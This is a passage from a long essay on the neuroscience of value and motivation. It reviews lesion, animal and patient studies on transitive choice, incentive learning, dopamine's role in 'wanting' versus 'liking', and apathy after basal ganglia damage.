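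Most of this work starts from the hypothesis that the brain compares options in a common currency. *Under construction* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2020) begins with the example of choosing a dessert in a pastry shop. Even this choice involves several features, since one cake may be richer and another cheaper. On the common-currency hypothesis, the brain combines these features into a single score for each cake, its subjective value, and picks the cake with the higher score. The same scale would let the buyer compare a cake with a cinema ticket.

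Some neurons seem to carry such a score. In monkeys choosing between juices, certain cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, fire according to how much the animal values the juice on offer. (Lesion researchers usually count the inner part of this region as vmPFC.) But recording from these cells cannot show that the monkey needs them to choose.

Economists arrived at a single scale for a different reason. If every option has a fixed score and a person always takes the higher one, her choices will be transitive, meaning that if she takes A over B and B over C, she will take A over C. A person whose choices are intransitive is easy to exploit. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, imagine a ticket seller who can keep charging a customer for swaps indefinitely because she prefers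 Adele to Beyoncé, Beyoncé to Celine Dion, and Celine Dion to Adele.

Conversely, if someone's choices among a set of options are transitive, an economist can always find scores that reproduce them, but those scores need not exist in the person's head. Walasek and Brown (2023) point out in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that many economists treat utility as a convenient way of describing what people choose, and make no claim about what goes on inside them.

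### Telling intransitivity from noise

Suppose a shop sells three chocolate bars. Bar A is the best and costs $3.00, B is middling and costs $2.40, and C is the worst and costs $1.80. Rita's rule is to take the better of two bars if their prices differ by less than a dollar, and the cheaper one otherwise. So she consistently takes A over B and B over C, but C over A, because C is $1.20 cheaper. No set of scores can reproduce her choices, since A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A.

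Tom ranks the bars afresh each time he chooses. On 80% of occasions his ranking is A, B, C, and on the other 20% it is C, B, A. If the shopkeeper offers him the three pairs one after another, his ranking may flip in between. The chance that his three choices form a cycle is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

The first term is the chance of Rita's cycle, and the second is the chance of the reverse cycle. So Tom looks intransitive about one time in six, although each of his choices came from an orderly ranking.

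To tell them apart, the shopkeeper has to offer each pair many times. If Tom ranks A above B on 80% of occasions and B above C on 80%, then both must be true on at least 60%, and whenever both are true he also ranks A above C. More generally, anyone who always chooses from some ranking, however often the ranking changes, must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

where P is the proportion of times the person makes that choice. Tom's total is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.8, which is within the limit. Rita's is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. Michel Regenwetter and his colleagues worked out how to test statistically whether someone has broken this limit or has merely appeared to by chance. The earlier studies of patients had simply counted cycles.

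### What patients choose

Fellows and Farah (2007), in *The Role of Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Decision Making*, asked whether vmPFC damage affects choice only when outcomes are uncertain. They showed people pairs of foods, colours or famous people and asked which of the two they preferred. Patients with vmPFC damage made more intransitive choices than healthy people, and damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes did not have this effect. Fellows and Farah concluded that the region is necessary for decisions under certainty too.

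Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, repeated the test with 15 vmPFC patients, eight people with other frontal damage and 23 healthy people. The items were fruits, vegetables, colours, landscapes and puppies, with 66 pairs in each category. The researchers ranked the items by how often each person had chosen them, then counted every choice that went against that ranking as an error. The five patients with damage on both sides of the brain averaged 40 errors in 330 choices, or about 12%. The ten with damage on one side (five left, five right) averaged about 24, or 7%. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

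As a group, the vmPFC patients were more erratic than either comparison group. But they did about as well as the others when asked which of two lines was longer or which of two men looked older, so they weren't just careless or confused by the format.

The patients also chose at a normal speed and, like healthy people, generally decided faster when the two items were far apart in their ranking. If the damage had made everything look about equally good, that pattern should have weakened or disappeared. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues therefore suggested that the patients compare values normally, but the value they attach to a given puppy or vegetable shifts from one trial to the next. Unlike EVR, these patients did not deliberate for hours, although the instructions did tell people to choose quickly.

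*Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (Camille, Griffiths and colleagues, 2011) used a stricter test from economics, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Suppose that on Monday a bar of chocolate costs $1 and a bag of crisps $2, and a shopper spends $6 on two of each. She could have bought three bars and one bag for $5, so she apparently prefers two of each. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she spends $7 on three bars and one bag, although two of each would have cost $6. Now she seems to prefer three bars and one bag. If she always wants more of each snack, no fixed scores for the bundles can explain both purchases.

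Camille and colleagues had people make real choices between different amounts of two snacks, and patients with vmPFC damage were more likely to contradict themselves in this way. This is weaker support for the earlier findings than it looks, because seven of the 15 patients in the 2012 study had also taken part in this one. The axiom has the same weakness as a count of cycles, because a shopper whose tastes vary a little from day to day will sometimes violate it.

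To separate the two explanations, Yu and colleagues asked 13 patients with vmPFC damage, ten with other frontal damage and 20 healthy people to choose between two artworks, two brands of chocolate bar or two gambles. Each category had five items, which made ten pairs, and each person saw every pair 15 times. This gave 39 tests of the inequality for the vmPFC patients, one for each person in each category. None showed a significant violation, while five of the 60 tests in healthy people did, four of them involving gambles.

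The patients were still less consistent than healthy people. In a separate set of items, where they saw each pairing only once, 9.9% of their choices went against their own ranking, compared with 5.7% for healthy people. These rates are roughly similar to those in the two earlier studies that used this measure. Yu and colleagues also fitted a model of how people accumulate evidence for one option or the other. The only setting that differed between the groups was the amount of random variation in the process, which was highest in the vmPFC patients. They concluded that people need the vmPFC for strong and reliable preferences but not for rational ones.

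But passing the test does not by itself show that a person has any preferences, because someone who tossed a coin for every choice would also pass, with a total of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The percentages for individual patients are more informative. One patient picked each of the other four artworks over their least favourite at least 93% of the time, far more often than coin tosses would produce. Another never chose one artwork over another more than 73% of the time, which is consistent with barely caring. But Yu and colleagues had deliberately chosen artworks that people tend to like about equally, so a healthy person might not care much either.

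The instability may also not be specific to vmPFC damage. Yu and colleagues found that people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes made inconsistent choices 9.1% of the time, almost as often as the vmPFC patients. They suspect that the use of gambles explains this, since other frontal regions help people deal with risk. *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* reports that mental fatigue makes healthy people's attitudes to risk more variable, in a way that resembles vmPFC damage. Tired people can still value things, so unstable choices alone don't show that someone has lost that ability.

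The damage can even reduce some kinds of irrationality. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, studied 17 people with medial prefrontal damage on one side and one rare patient with vmPFC damage on both sides. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win and then bet money on it. The patients' previous bets biased their next ones less than healthy people's did. Overall, Messimeris and colleagues describe the effects on consistency as small when they appear at all, and note that vmPFC patients still make decisions readily.

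### Silencing and disturbing the orbitofrontal cortex

Patients' brains have usually had years to adapt to the damage, but in animals, researchers can switch a region off for a few seconds and see how that affects a choice in progress.

Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, trained six rats to choose between different numbers of food pellets in two flavours. On average, the rats were indifferent between one pellet of the preferred flavour and about 1.65 of the other. The researchers then used light to silence the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex while the rats looked at the offers and chose. The average ratio stayed at about 1.65, and the choices became no noisier.

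The same light treatment disrupted the rats' behaviour in another task known to depend on this region, so the null result in six rats is unlikely to mean that the light didn't work. The comparison was also sensitive enough to detect a change of about a tenth in the average preference. The group had earlier found no effect on economic choice when it silenced the outer part of the region. They think several circuits can support this kind of choice in parallel.

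Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, got the opposite result. Their rats chose between different amounts of blackcurrant-flavoured and lemon-flavoured water. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex in 12 rats made them choose the larger reward less reliably and changed their usual flavour preferences. Silencing part of the striatum in six rats also made them worse at choosing the larger reward, but did not change their flavour preferences.

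The researchers then tested the rats with one option at a time. Rats with the orbitofrontal cortex silenced still responded faster to signals for bigger rewards. They could apparently still tell what each signal was worth, and had trouble only when they had to choose between two.

*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) describes an experiment in two monkeys that used timing to try to isolate comparison. The monkeys saw an offer of one juice, then an offer of another, and then chose. They could assess each juice as it appeared, but could compare the two only once they had seen the second. A very weak electric current in the orbitofrontal cortex made the choices noisier when applied during the second offer, but not during the first. The current did not shift how much of one juice the monkeys would trade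 for the other in either case, so it seems to have disturbed the comparison and left the values intact.

These results partly conflict. Ballesta and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which mice with a silenced orbitofrontal cortex fell back on simple routines, such as licking on the same side every time. That agrees better with Gore's results in rats than with Gardner's. The experiments differed in species, in the exact part of the region and in the method of silencing it, and any of these differences might matter. The monkey result is easier to reconcile with Gardner's. Stimulation adds noise to a region that is still connected to the rest of the brain, so it could disrupt a choice that other circuits would have handled if the region had been silenced. A region can therefore contribute to comparison without being necessary for it.

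### Whether the brain has a common currency

In 2021, the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that the brain does not, by default, choose by representing economic value on a single numerical scale, or common currency. Neurons whose activity rises with value are weak evidence for such a scale, because value correlates with many other things, including attention, arousal and the movement the animal is about to make. Psychologists can explain many choices by simple rules that don't require computing an overall value. An animal can also learn directly what to do in a situation, without storing what each option is worth.

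An older worry about the idea of a single common scale is that the brain has too many value signals. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (Stott and Redish, 2015) lists regions where activity varies with reward, including even the primary visual cortex. Some of these signals may direct attention or prepare a movement. Others may belong to separate decision systems that calculate value in different ways. If two of these systems rank the options differently, some other process has to determine the choice, and a common scale alone can't explain it.

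*Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) describes several replies from defenders of value signals. They have to explain why animals with orbitofrontal damage can still learn which objects bring a reward. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa, who co-wrote the monkey study, answers that the value an animal uses in learning is different from the value it uses in choosing, and that his monkeys are no longer learning when they choose. Others separate updating a value from retrieving it. These distinctions are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute. The stronger reply is causal evidence: if a small current in the right place at the right moment makes choices noisier without changing the rate of exchange, it is probably interfering with a real comparison. Still, that comparison was between two juices, and it doesn't show that the monkey uses the same scale for everything it wants.

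Walasek and Brown deny that people have a common scale for comparing different values. They describe a university choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index of 62 (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. If research and teaching are separate values, they argue, nothing determines whether 22 points of h-index outweigh three points of teaching. On their view, people choose by whichever value suits the context, or by comparing ranks, and this makes some inconsistency unavoidable.

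Walasek and Brown admit that they cannot prove a negative, and they argue mainly from the number of odd features of human choice that their view would explain. One could object that committees do trade research against teaching, however arbitrarily. They could answer that the committee invents an exchange rate for the occasion rather than using one it already had.

The lesion studies can't show which of these views is right, because the participants compared paintings with paintings and chocolate with chocolate. Passing the transitivity test doesn't require a common currency either, since someone who always took the bar with the most cocoa would pass without weighing cocoa against anything else. The dispute matters less here than it might seem, though. If Walasek and Brown are right, people can choose without putting all their options on one scale, so choice doesn't need affect as a universal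 currency. If they are wrong, the currency is a score, and someone would still have to show that people must feel it in order to choose.

### Pleasure that does not reach the choice

There is little evidence that damage to the vmPFC destabilises people's choices by dulling their pleasure. Messimeris and colleagues found one study in which vmPFC patients reported less happiness than people with other prefrontal damage. But in a larger group of combat veterans with penetrating brain injuries, those with vmPFC damage on both sides had no greater loss of pleasure. In a gambling experiment, patients also rated their winnings as pleasant in the normal way. The reviewers think the region may register pleasure without producing it.

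The more revealing experiment, reported in *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, used outcome devaluation. Patients with vmPFC damage learned normally which actions earned which foods, then ate one of the foods until they were full. They then rated that food's pleasantness normally, but kept choosing the action that earned it.

This is a more serious failure than noisy preferences, because at least in this test the patients' choices weren't goal-directed. They still had the feeling and could report how pleasant the food now was, but this didn't change what they did. For the feeling to change the choice, the brain has to update the score attached to the action, and that step seems to depend on the vmPFC.

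Because these patients still feel pleasure, we cannot conclude from them that people would go on comparing options without it. Someone who thinks comparison depends on felt valence could say that intact pleasure keeps the patients' preferences transitive. But their pleasure was also intact in the devaluation test, where it did not keep their choices in line with what they enjoyed. The damage disturbs evaluative valence, a score that has to stay attached to the right option and change when that option gets worse. With a less reliable score, people contradict themselves more often and are slower to give up what they no longer want, but they still choose.

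## How outcomes come to be wanted and how wanting starts action

In the devaluation test, patients with vmPFC damage could tell that a food had become less pleasant but kept choosing it. Healthy rats make a similar mistake if they haven't tasted the food since their appetite changed. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine thought this mistake was a clue to how an animal's goals get their value. Their experiments are probably the best evidence that goal-directed action depends on affect, although it is less clear that the animal has to feel anything.

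### Tasting the food again

Suppose a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then feeds it plenty of ordinary food and returns it to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. Although the rat now has less reason to press, Balleine found in 1992 that it presses about as much as a hungry rat unless it has previously eaten those pellets when it wasn't hungry. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated this result in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995). Likewise, a rat that learned to press when it was well fed does not press more when hungry until it has eaten the pellets in that state.

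An online essay, *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, describes a version with thirst. Sugar water is especially satisfying to a thirsty rat, but only rats that had drunk it while thirsty before acted as if they knew this.

Balleine and Dickinson also found the effect with illness. They let rats press a lever for sugar solution and later made them sick after drinking it. When the lever came back, only the rats that had tasted the solution again since their illness pressed less. The others went on pressing for a drink that they would have found disgusting. (The rats in the 1981 pellet experiment did have a chance to taste the food again, because the experimenters paired it with sickness repeatedly until the rats refused it.)

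Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, concluded that an animal has to learn what the outcome of an action is worth in a state such as hunger or thirst by experiencing the outcome in that state. They call this incentive learning. On their account, hunger and thirst do not directly change the value the animal gives to the outcome.

Tasting the pellets matters even when the rat is already full and knows that pressing produces them. On Dickinson and Balleine's account, hunger changes how good the pellets taste, and the rat's reaction when it eats them sets the value it attaches to them. The rat later uses this stored value to decide whether to press. A bodily need would then influence a plan only through pleasure or disgust.

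A 1995 experiment by Balleine, Garner and Dickinson supports this account. Rats again tasted two foods that had earlier made them sick, one after receiving an anti-nausea drug and the other without it. They then worked more for the food they had tasted with the drug. Apparently, the rats had to react to a food with something like nausea, not just taste it again, before it fully lost its value.

The basolateral amygdala, a part of the amygdala that receives information about tastes, sights and sounds, seems to matter for incentive learning. In 2003, Balleine and his colleagues reported that rats with damage there learned normally to press a lever and pull a chain for food but failed the devaluation test. They did not cut back on the action that earned a food after eating their fill of it, even though this gave them the experience that incentive learning requires. Researchers have disagreed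 about which parts of the amygdala are responsible for such effects. The result also leaves open whether the rats lost the affective reaction itself or only the ability to use it to store a new value.

In 2009, Kate Wassum, Balleine and others tried to separate how good a food tastes from how much an animal values it. They made rats hungrier, which normally makes sugar solution taste better and makes rats work harder for it. Then they blocked receptors for the brain's own opioids. When they blocked the receptors in the basolateral amygdala, the rats did not work harder, though their licking suggested that the sugar still became more palatable. When they blocked them in the ventral pallidum or part of the nucleus accumbens, two regions that respond to pleasant tastes, the rats worked harder even though the sugar did not become more palatable.

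So a food can gain value as a goal without the usual gain in palatability. This counts against the simplest version of Dickinson and Balleine's idea, in which the pleasure of the taste sets the value. They could reply that the rats had another good experience, such as relief from hunger, that licking would not show. But the case for pleasure would then depend on an experience that nobody has measured.

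Another explanation of incentive learning makes little reference to affect. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) describes a proposal by Nathaniel Daw and his colleagues in which two systems compete to control what an animal does. One system predicts the consequences of an action, and the other repeats actions that were rewarded before. The predictive system may already estimate that pellets are worth less to a full rat. But that estimate is uncertain because the rat has never eaten pellets when full, and the system with the more certain estimate controls behavior. Tasting the pellets while full reduces the uncertainty, and the rat stops pressing. On this view, the taste gives the rat information about a value it had already estimated rather than creating that value.

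Dickinson and colleagues found that the benefit of tasting the food depended on how long the rats had trained. This doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because both can account for it. Dickinson and Balleine would attribute it to habit, and Daw would say that the habit system's estimates are very certain after so much practice.

### Pleasure without pursuit

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that an animal that still enjoys food may not go and get any, though we might expect it to if pleasure gives outcomes their value. They distinguish "wanting", the pull a reward exerts, from "liking", the pleasure it gives. Their best evidence comes from animals without dopamine.

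Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed earlier research and added a study of rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the striatum. Such rats do not eat, and would starve beside food unless someone fed them through a tube. But when an experimenter squirts sugar solution into their mouths, they stick out their tongues and lick their paws, as other rats do, and they gape at a bitter taste. They can also learn to dislike a sweet taste that is followed by illness.

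Berridge and Robinson think dopamine gives rewards, and the cues that predict them, the power to attract an animal and set it in motion. They call this power incentive salience. This kind of motivation doesn't require the animal to have a plan. They also concluded that dopamine doesn't make rewards pleasant and isn't needed for learning about them.

Richard Palmiter's laboratory bred mice whose dopamine neurons cannot make dopamine. Within a few weeks of birth, these mice stop feeding properly, and they die unless they receive levodopa, a drug that the body converts into dopamine. Even without the drug, they prefer sugar water to plain water when they do drink. This means they can still compare options, one of the functions people assign to affect, although they have largely lost another, starting action.

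These animals also move very little, so they may leave food alone because they cannot fetch it, not because they don't want it. The mice that walk to a bottle and choose the sweeter one make this explanation less convincing, but it is hard to separate a movement problem completely from a lack of wanting. Rats still make the facial reactions after surgeons disconnect the brainstem from the rest of the brain, and many people would doubt that such a rat feels pleasure. "Liking" in this research therefore means a measurable reaction, which in an intact animal may or may not come with felt valence.

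### A cue for a disgusting taste

The animals without dopamine showed pleasure reactions but did not pursue rewards. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Mike Robinson (not the Robinson who co-wrote Berridge's earlier work) and Berridge looked for the reverse, a strong pull towards something an animal had only ever found disgusting. They used salt water about three times as salty as the sea.

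Rats won't usually drink the salt solution, so the researchers squirted it into their mouths through a tube. Before each squirt, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound. A second lever, on the opposite wall, appeared before squirts of sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

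After at least 50 pairings, 12 rats received injections that imitate the body's signals of severe salt loss, a state they had never been in before. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats approached it the first time it appeared and within a few seconds were sniffing and gnawing it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Five days later, after their salt levels had recovered, the lever attracted them much less.

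The rats had not tasted the salt water since the injections, so they couldn't have been remembering enjoying it. They had to combine their knowledge that a very salty taste followed the lever with their current need for salt. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) traces this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that bodily states change the appeal of a learned cue much as they change the appeal of food itself.

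Zhang and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already put the idea into an equation. In the form Robinson and Berridge give, it says roughly:

pull of the cue = (learned value + log κ) + γ × value of what comes later

Here κ (kappa) stands for the current state of the brain and body, and γ (gamma) discounts later rewards. Suppose the learned value of the salt lever is −2 and no later reward follows. In the rat's normal state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the cue's pull stays at −2. If salt loss raises κ to 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3, the pull becomes about +1 and the rat approaches.

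The equation gives the correct sign, but Dayan and Berridge acknowledge that it doesn't explain how the brain makes the change. Raising κ for every cue would have made the sugar lever more attractive too. The rat must have remembered that this particular lever meant a salty taste, not just something bad. No one had yet worked out the full calculation.

Robinson and Berridge's result rules out the claim that an outcome can attract an animal only after the animal has found it pleasant. It is much weaker evidence against Dickinson and Balleine's 1994 account, which distinguished the influence of cues from the value of an action's outcome. They held that cues can motivate an animal in a new motivational state before it has experienced the outcome in that state, and that only the value of an action's outcome requires incentive learning.

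The salt lever was only a cue, since gnawing it never produced salt. Dayan and Berridge think the rats would probably have approached it even if doing so had left them worse off, so approaching it wasn't goal-directed action as the term is defined in animal learning. When salt-depleted rats have had to perform a specific action to get salt, they have often failed to do so until they tasted salt again while depleted. One exception is a 1968 experiment in which salt-depleted rats pressed more on a lever that had earlier been associated with salt. That lever was both a cue and a means of getting salt, so it is hard to tell which role made them press more.

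The two effects also seem to depend on different mechanisms. According to Dayan and Berridge, drugs that block dopamine weaken the pull of cues but leave incentive learning intact. If so, a bodily need can affect an animal's behaviour in at least two ways. A fast process that depends on dopamine draws the animal towards whatever cue is present, while a slower one works through experience of the outcome and can change what the animal does to get that outcome.

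The salt-depleted rats showed some liking as well as wanting. More than 80% of them made pleasure reactions, such as licking their paws, to the lever itself, mostly towards the end of each appearance. This timing doesn't support the idea that the lever drew them in by making them imagine a pleasant taste, because the rats were already at the lever when most of these reactions occurred. Nor does a 1982 experiment in which rats without a neocortex still revalued what they had learned about salt. But neither finding excludes an earlier feeling that didn't show on the rats' faces.

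Dopamine recordings show a similar reversal. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), the taste of salt normally lowers the activity of a rat's dopamine neurons below its resting level. In salt-depleted rats, the same taste produced peaks larger than those the researchers had seen for sugar. The signal marks the same taste as bad or good depending on what the body needs. It fits the definition of evaluative valence whether or not the rat feels the change.

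### People who stop acting by themselves

Unlike animals, some people who have stopped acting can tell us what they still care about. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* (Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens, 2020) describes patients who talk about their plans and know what they want to do but cannot get themselves to begin. The problem can range from apathy, in which people do less than they used to, to akinetic mutism, in which they are awake but barely move or speak.

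Auto-activation deficit lies towards the severe end. It usually follows damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum and the pallidum. People with the syndrome rarely start a conversation or a task, and many say their minds are empty. But they can often do things when asked, though they may need further prompts to finish.

*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation collapsed after a heroin overdose. When he woke from a 15-day coma, he neither spoke nor began any activity unless someone prompted him. His voice was so quiet and hurried that he was hard to understand, but he could speak up for a while when asked. He did not complain about his condition. He told the doctors he had no feelings, though he might have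 some in an exceptionally intense situation. The doctors could not provoke any emotional reaction in him.

LD had apparently lost feeling and initiative together, so his case could support the view that people need feelings to act. Testing that view requires measuring a patient's reaction to a reward separately from what the patient does to get it.

In *Disconnecting force from money*, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) had people squeeze a hand grip in two tasks. In one, people squeezed at different strengths on instruction. In the other, they could win money, and the amount depended on the stake and how hard they squeezed. The researchers also recorded skin conductance as a sign of how strongly people reacted to the money. They tested 13 patients with auto-activation deficit, who had damage to the striatum and pallidum on both sides, and 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking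 medication. Parkinson's disease reduces dopamine in the striatum and often makes people apathetic.

The patients with Parkinson's and those with auto-activation deficit squeezed equally well when instructed to, and their skin responses to the money were similar. The Parkinson's patients adjusted their effort to the sum on offer, but the patients with auto-activation deficit did not. Healthy people also adjust their effort. In *Common and Distinct Neural Substrates for Approach- and Avoidance-Motivated Actions* (2026), the grip force of 29 participants rose with the amount of money they stood to win or lose. Messimeris and colleagues note in their review that vmPFC damage only moderately weakens the effect of reward on effort, whereas damage to the lower parts of the striatum and pallidum abolishes it.

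Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage disconnects movement from the affective evaluation of a reward. That seems fair, since the patients' muscles worked, they understood the task, and their bodies reacted to the money, but they didn't try harder for larger amounts. However, as in the gambling task, the skin response registers arousal, not pleasure, so a patient could sweat at the sight of a banknote and still feel little about it. In addition, the comparison group had a disease that can itself blunt emotion.

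A related experiment with healthy people gives another reason to doubt that effort depends on a conscious feeling about the prize. In *How the brain translates money into force* (2007), people squeezed harder for larger sums even when they could not report the amount, which still activated a region at the base of the forebrain. They can't have squeezed harder because they found the thought of winning the larger sum pleasant, though they might still have felt some excitement they couldn't explain.

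### A patient whose motivation returned with a drug

Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, studied a 41-year-old man, KD, after strokes in the pallidum on both sides of his brain. He had been outgoing but became withdrawn. He lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. When he moved flat, he left his music system in its boxes because he "couldn't be bothered", although he had been an enthusiast. He spent most of the day sitting at home, waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook.

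KD had normal intelligence, strength and coordination. He did not seem depressed and scored below the cut-off on several depression scales. He knew that he had changed but showed little concern about it.

The researchers tested him with eye movements, which take almost no effort. In one game, a traffic light went from red to amber to green, and KD had to look at a target as soon as possible after the green appeared. The reward fell quickly with every moment of delay:

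reward in pence = 150 × e^(−t/100)

where t is the time since green in milliseconds. A movement that began exactly at green earned £1.50, one at 100 milliseconds earned about 55p, and one at 250 milliseconds earned about 12p. Moving before green cost 10p. People need around 200 milliseconds to plan an eye movement, so anyone who wanted the large rewards had to start planning during amber and risk the fine.

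Healthy men made 42% of their movements early, and half of these were correctly timed. KD made only 8% early, and most of those were mistakes. He nearly always waited for the green light and, unlike the other players, did not take more chances as the game went on.

This might mean only that he disliked risk, but a second game had no fines. A target appeared on the left or the right, and only one side paid. Healthy people took 206 milliseconds on average to look towards the paying side and 219 to look towards the other. KD took 235 milliseconds for the paying side and 236 for the other, so the money made no difference to his speed.

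An hour after he took a single dose of levodopa, he reached the paying side in 211 milliseconds and the other side in 238. He also began to anticipate the green light, making 43% of his movements early by the end of the session. Healthy people who took the same dose in a blinded trial did not change in this way. After several weeks of treatment, his apathy had improved moderately. When the doctors stopped the levodopa for four weeks, the difference between the paying and non-paying sides disappeared again.

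They next gave him ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors. His eye movements became faster overall and were again faster towards the paying side. He talked more spontaneously, took more interest in what was going on around him and found a job. His score on the initiative and interest parts of an apathy questionnaire fell from 8 out of 12, which is abnormal, to 4, which is normal.

KD is one patient, and he knew when he was taking a drug. Practice probably made him faster too, since his eye movements were quicker during the break from treatment than before he started. But practice should have sped up movements to both sides, so it doesn't explain why he became faster toward the rewarded side on levodopa, lost that advantage without it and regained it on ropinirole. Adam and colleagues suggest that dopamine may have helped him overcome the effort of acting as well as learn.

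The treatment does not work for everyone. LD took up to 750 milligrams of levodopa a day with no change. His injury was more widespread than KD's and mainly affected the striatum, so there may have been less left for the drug to act on. Apathy probably has several causes, as Adam and colleagues say. An influential model by Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois divides it into emotional, cognitive and auto-activation types. But in *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* (2017), Del-Monte, Bayard and colleagues found little evidence for the auto-activation type in people with Parkinson's, and mixed evidence for the emotional type.

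### Recovering drive without recovering the ability to plan

LD eventually improved, without an effective drug. Three years after his overdose, he was choosing films to watch and going shopping regularly. He said he had more thoughts and stronger emotions, and was dreaming again. Between 15 months and three years after the injury, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%.

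His thinking hardly improved over the same period. He still did badly on tests of memory, mental flexibility and sorting cards by a rule, and he depended on others to organise anything complicated. Riveros and colleagues point out that his injuries were worse in the upper part of the striatum, which they associate with planning, and had spared most of the lower part, which they associate with motivation.

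The paper also mentions two earlier patients who form a double dissociation. One, with damage to the lower pallidum on both sides, had a behavioural disorder but no problems with planning. The other, with damage to the upper pallidum on both sides, had problems with planning but could still start things on his own. So the ability to work out how to reach a goal and the drive to pursue it are at least partly separate in people.

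LD's case, however, doesn't separate drive from feeling, because his emotions faded and returned along with his initiative. Of the cases so far, it best supports the view that feelings move people to act. But we would also expect this pattern if one circuit supported both, or if people who do more have more to feel something about.

### What the patients are missing

Unlike EVR, people with auto-activation deficit do stop acting. One could conclude that drive is necessary for agency, which is hard to dispute if "drive" means whatever starts an action, since a person in whom nothing did so would not act. The more interesting claim is that an agent needs a drive of its own, and the patients are less clear evidence for that than they seem. When someone told Schmidt's patients how hard to squeeze, they did so as accurately as the comparison group. They could match their actions to a target as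 long as another person had set it.

Godefroy, Batrancourt and colleagues (2022), in *Functional connectivity correlates of reduced goal-directed behaviors in behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia*, used this contrast to test people with a form of dementia that often causes apathy. Each person spent seven minutes alone in a waiting room with things like magazines and games. Later, they had ten minutes with an easy questionnaire that they could answer only by exploring the room. If someone did little in the first period and much more in the second, the researchers took this as a sign of trouble starting things unprompted, because the questionnaire had supplied the goal.

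Prompted behaviour may be goal-directed, or it may be just an automatic response to the sound of a command. Outcome devaluation could help distinguish the two. If a patient stopped carrying out a request after learning that the result had become useless, the action would have depended on its outcome. Schmidt's experiment did not test this. The patients did not work harder for more money, which suggests that value had little influence on how much effort they made, but it may still have influenced which of two actions they would take if someone made them choose.

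The evidence does separate knowing that an outcome is good, reacting to it and acting for it. Palmisano's patients can describe what they want and still not begin. Rats without dopamine react to sugar but do not look for it, and Schmidt's patients reacted to money but did not work harder for more. In each case some kind of evaluation is present but the action is missing, which suggests that the link between value and action is broken, not that value is absent.

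That link need not be a feeling. Nothing in KD's recovery shows that money first had to become more enjoyable. A single dose of levodopa changed his eye movements within an hour, and the researchers measured how fast he looked towards a reward, not how pleased he was to get it. People who strained harder for sums they couldn't report were also responding to a value they hadn't consciously considered. Feelings aren't enough to keep people active, either. Palmisano and colleagues cite a study in which people with damage to the outer part of the frontal lobes could still feel and report negative emotions, but were more apathetic than people with damage nearer the middle.

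None of these people acted normally while feeling nothing at all, as a defender of felt valence can point out. LD comes closest to having felt nothing, and he did very little. But his case can't show that the loss of feeling caused his inactivity, because basal ganglia damage also affects the circuit from value to action. Showing that would require a patient who had lost only the feeling, with the circuit intact, and who stopped acting anyway.

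## Where value sits in a learning system

A signal that marks outcomes as good or bad could affect behaviour at the moment of choice, as when someone pictures two restaurants and picks the one she expects to enjoy. It could also act earlier, during learning, by strengthening behaviour that turned out well, which might then run without further evaluation. Most experiments so far can't separate these possibilities, because brains evaluate, act and learn all at once. Machines often stop learning before anyone uses them, so it matters whether an agent needs the signal for choosing or for learning.

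### Following the gradient of anticipated feeling

The psychologist Amitai Shenhav places value at the moment of choice and thinks it consists of feelings. In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, Shenhav proposes that affect is the only form of value that drives motivated behaviour, with no separate calculation of reward. In most models of decision-making, by contrast, people calculate how much reward each option will bring and choose the option with the most. These models treat feelings as a by-product of the calculation, one of its inputs, or a rival "hot" system that interferes with it.

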